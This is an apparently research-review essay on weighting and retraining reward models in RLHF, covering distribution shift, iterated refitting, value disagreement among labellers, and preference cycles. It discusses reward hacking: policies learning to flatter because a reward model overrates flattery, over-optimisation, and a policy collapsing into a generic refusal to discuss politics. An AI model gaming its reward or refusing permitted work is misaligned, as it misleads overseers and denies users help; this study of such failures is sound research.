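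*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that, in fairly general settings, reweighting observations from an old distribution to represent a new one takes roughly e^KL observations, where KL is the divergence of the new distribution from the old. Best-of-16 sampling has a KL divergence of at most 1.8 per response, or 3.7 per pair, so it requires around 40 comparisons. A policy with a KL divergence of 10 per response, or 20 per pair, would need about 485 million. Reweighting old comparisons is therefore plausible for best-of-n with small n, but not for most reinforcement learning.

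### Averaging when the data have shifted

Flattening the ratios makes the estimate steadier but corrects only part of the shift. In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) raise the ratios to several powers between 0 and 1, fit a linear regression with each, and average the regressions, so they don't have to choose a single power. If no linear model of this form is exactly right, the average's error on the new data, divided by the error with the best possible averaging weights, tends to one.

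For shifted data, this result is the closest counterpart to Hansen and Racine's theorem. It requires the ratios to be bounded, and the error in estimating them must be small compared with the best average's error. It also assumes that the candidates are versions of one regression with a fixed number of terms, so it doesn't cover fine-tuned reward models.

*Addressing Parameter Choice Issues in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Aggregation* (Dinu, Holzleitner and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that allows neural networks as candidates and fits the averaging weights by least squares. The method measures directly, on unlabelled new data, how much the candidates' predictions overlap. It uses reweighted old labels only to estimate how well each candidate matches the outcomes. The overlap would be easy to measure for reward models, because a developer can score any number of the policy's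 outputs without asking raters.

As the data grow, the average's excess error is at most twice that of the best weights, if the ratios are bounded and accurate. The method beat importance-weighted selection on all seven datasets tested, which covered text, images and sensor signals.

In the same study, averaging with weights fitted to the old data, without correcting for the shift, beat importance-weighted selection on at least five of the seven datasets, as did a simple majority vote. However, the shifts came from changes such as a new sensor or a new product category, and no policy was being trained to exploit the candidates' mistakes.

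### Fresh labels on current outputs

The direct remedy is to ask people to compare responses from the current policy. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested this at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter policy. A larger reward model, trained on human feedback, stood in for the raters. They compared several schedules:

- **Offline.** All comparisons use responses from the starting policy.
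- **Periodic.** After every 25,600 comparisons, the team retrains the reward model and the policy from scratch, and the new policy supplies the next responses.
- **Online.** The reward model and the policy both change a little after every 64 comparisons.

Asghari and colleagues' best method matched offline training on 200,000 comparisons with fewer than 20,000. Fresh responses account for only part of this, because the online method also uses an ensemble to choose informative pairs and adds a small constant to each training signal. Without the constant, online training eventually collapsed. The researchers note that periodic training improves as the interval shrinks, but retraining from scratch that often takes too much computation.

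Refitting only the averaging weights takes far fewer ratings. In the flattery example, 100 fresh ratings of the new outputs would reduce the average's expected error from 1.73 to about 0.69, where the lowest possible is 0.68.

A developer should also compare the current policy's responses with the starting model's. If the policy now flatters in every answer, comparing two of its answers can't show how much flattery raises the score, because both scores include the same bonus for it.

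### Refitting the weights each round

New weights produce a new policy, which can make those weights wrong again. In the example, suppose A overrates every flattering response by three points, B has no bias for or against them, and flattery doesn't change true quality. With cross-validation weights, the average gives flattery a bonus of 1.73 points, and training with a KL coefficient of 0.38 then produces a policy that flatters half the time.

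In each round, the developer collects ratings of the latest policy's outputs, refits the weights and trains another policy from the starting model. The table compares fitting the weights to only the latest ratings with fitting them to all ratings so far, using equal numbers from the original data and each round.

| Round | Weight on A, latest ratings | Flattering outputs | Weight on A, all ratings | Flattering outputs |
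|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 50% | 0.58 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 3% | 0.23 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 37% | 0.27 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.18 | 4% | 0.30 | 10% |

With only the latest ratings, the problem returns in the third round. The second policy rarely flatters, so its outputs contain little evidence against A, and A regains its weight. Pooling ratings across rounds keeps the earlier evidence against A and makes the weights much steadier.

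*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* found a similar advantage for pooling when retraining whole reward models. In each of four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters, and nearly every method was run with eight seeds. Training the new reward model on all the comparisons so far gave higher gold rewards than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample from every round. The advantage was clearest at KL distances between 50 and 200. Beyond about 200, gold rewards turned negative for the first round's policies but stayed positive for the fourth round's.

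Averaging the reward models from successive rounds did not work as well as pooling their data. With the smaller reward models, the plain mean did about as well as the newest reward model alone. Equal weights may be a poor choice here because the earliest reward model counts as much as the latest, though it was not trained on outputs like the current ones. The study didn't test fitted weights, which could have reduced the earliest model's influence.

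Restarting the policy from the starting model in every round was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from an over-optimised predecessor often failed to recover. Even with the best choices, gains levelled off after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained after four.

### When retraining makes matters worse

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that repeated retraining can reinforce errors instead of removing them. The policy's outputs become the next reward model's training data, so today's policy influences tomorrow's scores. They calculate the policy's full incentive when it takes this into account:

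effective reward = current score + expected effect of retraining on this response.

The second term discounts a response if labelling it would show that the reward model had overrated it. Standard training leaves this term out, so the policy shifts towards responses that the reward model overrates, and these fill the next dataset.

Accurate labels should correct such errors, unless the reward model is too simple to fit them. In small simulations, Gauthier and colleagues found that collapse was particularly likely when the reward model couldn't represent true quality, and that a larger reward model helped substantially. Refitting only the averaging weights carries a similar risk. With five fixed candidates and weights that sum to one, only four numbers can be adjusted, and no choice of weights can remove an error that all five candidates share.

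Further experiments tested a correction on a language model with 1 billion parameters, over 500 rounds of best-of-8. One version estimates the missing term from how the reward model's predictions changed at its last update. On 817 questions, a judge model chose this version's answers 242 times and those from standard training 201 times, with 374 ties. A version that also used the labelling model when choosing responses won 440 comparisons and lost 256, but it had information that standard training lacked. The experiments did not compare the correction with pooling all past labels or with averaging several reward models.

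### An experiment on how often to refit

No published study appears to have varied how often averaging weights are refitted. An experiment could start by training a policy on the average of five fixed reward models and saving it at KL distances of, say, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 from the starting model. At each point, raters would compare about 1,000 pairs of new responses, including pairs with one response from the current policy and one from the starting model. Half of the prompts would be used to fit the weights and the other half to test them.

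The experimenter would then test the weights from each point on the comparisons from every later point. This would show how far the policy can move before old weights do worse than equal weights or the best single candidate. If the fitted weights barely change between points, frequent refitting is unnecessary.

A second stage would train new policies under three schedules: never refitting the weights, refitting them every 30 units of KL distance, and refitting them every 10. Every schedule should use the same total number of labels, because otherwise the most frequent one would benefit from extra data. Further runs should use equal weights and retrain the candidate reward models on the fresh labels. The outcome is human preference between the final policies at equal KL distance, over several seeds. If retraining the candidates helps much more than refitting the weights, the main problem is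 error that the candidates share, which a better refitting schedule won't fix.

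## Do the candidates disagree about facts or about what is good?

The theory of averaging assumes that every candidate approximates the same right answer. In Hansen and Racine's regressions, this is the average outcome μ, and for reward models it is the true quality g. But two reward models may score a response differently because the people who labelled their training data want different things. In that case, neither score is necessarily wrong, and averaging them gives a compromise between the two standards rather than a better estimate of either.

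Better data would settle a disagreement between candidates over who is president of South Africa, because that is a question of fact. A disagreement over whether an assistant should give a blunt medical prognosis may be about what is good, in which case more labels would only help each candidate estimate its own labellers' preferences more precisely.

When reward models have only one standard to learn, disagreement between them is a fair sign that they haven't learned it well. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained five models on separate parts of a dataset in which one language model supplied all the labels. The five models' average prediction was right 92.0% of the time on the 10% of comparisons where they disagreed least, and 59.4% of the time on the 10% where they disagreed most.

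### The scale can decide the outcome

Suppose candidate A scores three responses 1, 0.7 and 0, and candidate B scores them 0, 0.7 and 1. The middle response is a compromise that both rate fairly highly. The table shows the averages with weights of 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B, and how two changes affect them.

| Response | Both score the compromise 0.7 | Both score it 0.3 | Both score it 0.3, then B's scores double |
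|---|---|---|---|
| A's favourite | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Compromise | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| B's favourite | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The compromise wins in the first case, A's favourite in the second and B's favourite in the third. Doubling B's scores reverses the result even though it doesn't change B's rankings.

If A and B were estimating the same quantity, the correct scale for each would be the one that best matches that quantity. When they represent different values, there is no shared quantity to match. Using held-out labels to put them on a common scale doesn't solve this, because a Bradley-Terry gap measures how consistently people choose, not how much they care. Someone who always picks the slightly shorter answer implies a larger gap than someone who picks the answer with a vital safety warning nine times out of ten.

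### What held-out loss rewards

On held-out comparisons between A's favourite and B's favourite, the original candidates A and B have gaps of 1 and −1, so an average with weight w on A has a gap of 2w − 1. The log loss is lowest when sigmoid(2w − 1) equals the share of labels for A's favourite, or is as close to it as the limits on w allow.

| Source of the labels | Share preferring A's favourite | Best weight on A |
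|---|---|---|
| Half from each side, all consistent | 50% | 0.50 |
| 60% from A's side, all consistent | 60% | 0.70 |
| 75% from A's side, all consistent | 75% | 1.00 |
| Half from each side; A's side picks its favourite 95% of the time, B's side 65% | 65% | 0.81 |
| 40% from A's side; A's side picks its favourite 95% of the time, B's side 60% | 62% | 0.74 |

Cross-validation therefore gives more weight to candidates that agree with whoever supplied most of the labels, and with the most consistent labellers. B loses all its weight once the labellers who side with A supply about 73% of consistent labels. In the last row, a minority of labellers outweighs the majority because its labels are more consistent.

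The exact weights again depend on the scale. If the gaps were 3 and −3, a 60% share would give A a weight of 0.57 instead of 0.70. The theorems guarantee only that the weights are still the best ones for predicting the next label from the same pool of people. Held-out loss can't show whether those people should decide what the policy does.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

The same thing happens inside a single reward model when its training data pool labels from different people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity, mood or instructions.

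They prove that, with unlimited data on all pairs of responses, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating another. Suppose 60% of labellers side with A in the three-response example, and everyone always picks what they prefer. A's favourite then wins 60% of its comparisons, the compromise 50%, and B's favourite 40%. These percentages are the same whether the compromise is worth 0.7 or 0.3 to everyone. A reward model trained on the pooled labels would therefore choose A's favourite even at 0.7, where averaging two separate models chose the compromise.

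Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. To put numbers on it, suppose the information annoys 80% of users by one unit and benefits the other 20% by ten units. Mentioning the grants then benefits users by 1.2 units on average, but 80% of the labels are against it.

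No method of fitting comparisons solves this in general. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that even with unlimited comparisons from just two labellers, any method's estimate of their mean reward can be arbitrarily far off. A regression could recover the mean from numerical ratings if those ratings were comparable between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could itself be dangerous.

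They also identify a case in which pooling is harmless. If hidden context only adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, then under mild conditions the Borda ranking matches the ranking by mean utility. The averaging theorems assume roughly this situation.

Candidate reward models trained on the same pool of preferences with different seeds should approach the same Borda ranking as the data grow, so their disagreement fades even where the people who gave the preferences still disagree. A penalty on disagreement among the candidates would then miss the responses that people disagree about most.

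Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train one model to output a distribution of scores for each response, which stays wide where the labels conflict. They tested it on a dataset in which half of the labels favour the more helpful response and half favour the more harmless one. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into misbehaving. The best version of their model, which scores each response by a value near the bottom of its distribution, did so on 13.4%. It was 66.2% accurate on the helpfulness labels, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

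### Duplicate responses and duplicate candidates

The Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the data. Suppose 70% of people rank three responses X, Y, Z, and the other 30% rank them Y, Z, X. X wins 70% of its comparisons and Y wins 65%, so X comes first. If a reworded copy of Z is added and nobody's preferences change, X still wins 70%, but Y beats the copy every time and rises to 77%, so Y comes first.

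Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard fitting can give substantially different results when someone adds a near-copy of a response. They fix this by weighting each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. Near-copies then split one weight between them. In the example, Z and its copy would each count half, and Y would return to 65%.

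A case study illustrated the problem with descriptions of Paris and simulated labellers who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art with standard fitting, but barely moved the scores with the weighted version. The study used one prompt and deliberately unbalanced data, so it doesn't show how often duplicates matter in practice.

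These results concern duplicate responses, but duplicate reward models raise a similar problem. If reward models A and B have equal weights, their top-rated responses tie at 0.5. Adding a second copy of A raises A's top-rated response to 0.67 and lowers B's to 0.33, so whoever chooses the candidate models can bias the result.

Cross-validation weights are less affected by this, because an exact copy adds no new weighted averages to choose from. Copies don't change the worst-case minimum either. A penalty on squared weights, like Zhu and Zou's, weakens the protection, because splitting A's weight between two copies lowers the penalty, which favours giving A more total weight.

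However, fitted weights don't protect against duplicate labels. If one side's comparisons appear twice in the held-out data, that side's share of the data rises and the weights shift toward that side. The developer then has to monitor the mix of labellers instead of the list of models.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Sometimes no ranking fits the majority's choices. Suppose a third of people rank three responses X, Y, Z, a third rank them Y, Z, X, and a third rank them Z, X, Y. Two thirds prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. A score that matched these majorities would need r(X) > r(Y) > r(Z) > r(X), which is impossible. A weighted average of reward models is also a single score, so no choice of weights can match all three majorities.

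Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the winner then depends on which pairs the labellers saw. If they compared X with Y and Y with Z, but never X with Z, a Bradley-Terry fit scores X 0.69 above Y and Y 0.69 above Z. It therefore predicts that 80% of people prefer X to Z, when only 33% do.

To see how common cycles are, they used HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained a reward model for each attribute and treated the five models as separate annotators, with lower complexity and verbosity counting as better. For each prompt, they compared 20 responses in pairs and recorded which one most of the five models scored higher. The resulting preference graph contained at least one cycle for 57% of prompts.

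That figure is weak evidence of how often real groups of people have cyclic preferences, because the five attributes are not people and the reward models matched the held-out ratings only 59% to 78% of the time. Noise alone can also create cycles. If five annotators ranked responses at random, any three responses would form a cycle about 7% of the time. Since 20 responses contain 1,140 triples, nearly every graph would contain a cycle.

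The same study shows that optimising the average of different standards can make a policy unhelpful. Pásztor and colleagues trained a small policy on the mean of the five scores, and it collapsed into a generic apology for being unable to discuss politics. The five reward models preferred its responses to the starting model's 89% of the time for low complexity and 85% for brevity, but only 32% for helpfulness. They explain that complexity and verbosity offered the highest rewards, so differences in the scale of the scores determined the outcome here as well.

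### One policy for people who disagree

Defenders of averaging can reply that a developer must still produce one policy, which will favour some preferences over others however it is trained, and that explicit weights at least make the choice visible. This is a good reply to objections to using weights at all, but it doesn't justify using held-out loss to choose them. One policy can also give different people different answers.

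As an alternative, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, let the weights vary by input. They trained a reward model with four scoring components, called experts, and a router that sets the experts' weights for each input. They tested it on simulated robots, with labels from up to 100 annotators. On six walking and running tasks, policies trained with four experts averaged 84.3 on a standard scale, compared with 77.4 for one expert. The difference was negligible with labels from only ten annotators, and the experts didn't help on a task where the annotators almost always agreed.

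The advantage also grew when Yuan and colleagues reversed labels at random, so its growth doesn't clearly show that the experts learned different standards. The router also bases its weights on the robot's movements and has no information about who is judging them, so a movement gets the same score for two people who want different things from it.

For a language model, the equivalent would be weights that depend on the prompt, so that a legal question and a request for a poem get different mixtures. If the weights also depended on the response, a policy could learn to write responses that shift weight to whichever reward model scores them highest. Weights that depend on the person would directly address conflicting values, but they need labels from identified people and some information about each user.

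*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains one policy for everyone but protects the worst-off group. It starts with several reward models, assigns each labeller to the one that best explains their choices, refits each model to its own labellers, and repeats. Each step of policy training then aims to raise the score of the group with the lowest average score at that point.

In the three-response example, this rule picks the compromise if both groups value it at 0.7. If they value it at only 0.3, the rule picks each group's favourite half the time, which gives each group an average of 0.5. The scale matters here too, but in the opposite direction. If B's scores double, the policy gives B's favourite only a third of the time, because that is enough to keep the two groups' averages equal.

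Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the labellers. When one group had ten times as many labellers as the other, a single reward model was right on only 42% of the smaller group's comparisons. In three tests, policies trained with such models beat the starting model 45% to 46% of the time by the smaller group's standards, compared with 56% to 60% for the worst-off-group method. Part of this difference comes from the data, because the method learned its groups from evenly split labellers. When single reward models were also trained on evenly split labels, their policies won 52% to 54% of the time. Each comparison used only 50 prompts, so the standard errors are about seven percentage points.

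The method requires the labellers' identities and a fixed number of groups, chosen in advance. It gives a group of 1% the same protection as a group of 99%, which is a choice about whose preferences count, just as choosing weights is.

### General preference models

A general preference model takes two responses and predicts the probability that people prefer one to the other. Because it doesn't give each response a single score, it can represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Developers can then train a policy to beat other policies' responses instead of maximising a score. When three responses form a symmetric cycle, the usual solution is a policy that gives each one a third of the time.

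Pásztor and colleagues train a policy to give a first answer and then improve on it when prompted. In the symmetric cycle, it gives all three responses in turn, so every user sees their favourite within three attempts. Three independent draws would include it only 70% of the time. In the HelpSteer2 experiment, the five reward models scored the policy's first answers higher than the starting model's 73% of the time on average, compared with 59% for the policy trained on the mean score. But this measure favoured Pásztor and colleagues' policy, which had been trained on the share of the five models that scored an answer higher.

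Formenti and colleagues argue that this extra flexibility may make general preference models easier to exploit, because they have to estimate more from the same labels. In their simple example, there are K responses with n labels for each pair, and a single score does describe everyone's preferences. A reward model can pool all K − 1 comparisons that involve a response, while an unrestricted preference model must estimate each pair from its own n labels. The upper bound on the preference model's largest error is greater than the reward model's by a factor that grows like √K. For 20 responses and 95% confidence, the bound is about 2.7 times as large.

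They call this a heuristic argument, and it compares upper bounds, not measured errors. A neural preference model also applies what it learns from some pairs to others, which should narrow the gap. Where preferences are cyclic, a reward model has an error that more data cannot remove. Still, the argument is a reason to stay with a score unless there is good evidence of cycles.

A developer can also keep the average and use cross-validation only within groups of labellers who share a standard. Within each group, candidates get more weight the lower their held-out loss on that group's choices. The developer then sets the weights between groups openly, by whatever rule they are prepared to defend. This requires knowing which disagreements are about facts and which are about what is good.

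### Data that would separate the two kinds

Ordinary preference data can't distinguish disagreement about facts from disagreement about what is good. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous, one-off choices reveal only the average preference on each comparison. An even split may mean that everyone is guessing, that two equal camps hold firm views, or that everyone is indifferent but had no way to report a tie.

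Repeated labels from the same people separate guessing from firm views. Saravanan and colleagues show that

rate at which two people disagree − rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier label = (lasting disagreement) / 2.

Lasting disagreement is the variance of people's average choices, with the two options coded as +1 and −1. It is 0 if everyone has the same average choice and 1 if half of people always choose one option and half always choose the other. Suppose that, for some type of prompt, two people disagree 45% of the time and one person asked twice gives different answers 15% of the time. The lasting disagreement is then 0.6.

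People can be quite inconsistent when they repeat a comparison. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten participants who repeated 75 comparisons after three days preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. In Saravanan and colleagues' model, two people disagree at most half the time on average, so this self-disagreement rate of 32% would limit lasting disagreement to 0.36.

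Estimating this for a whole topic is practical. With the rates in the example above, 400 repeated labels and 400 comparisons between different people would give a standard error of about 0.06. Classifying individual comparisons is much harder. Under Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee, a single comparison could need about 3,800 repeated pairs and 15,000 ordinary labels, even if the true values are at least 0.2 from the chosen cut-offs. They tested the method only on synthetic data. Developers should also let labellers declare a tie or decline to answer, since repeated labels don't reveal indifference.

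Repeated labels cannot explain why a disagreement lasts. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that one labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both would label consistently, and the remedy is clearer instructions. Discarding inconsistent labellers can also change the majority's verdict. In one of their datasets, it reversed the verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases.

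A lasting disagreement can also be about facts, if two people hold different beliefs and neither checks them. To test for this, a developer could record who labels each comparison, show those people reliable sources on the disputed facts, and ask them to relabel the same comparisons. A control group would relabel without seeing the sources, to account for ordinary inconsistency. If the sources bring people's labels closer together, the developer can treat the disagreement as error and use cross-validation to set the weights. If people understand the question in the same way and accept the same facts but still choose differently, someone has to decide whose preferences count.
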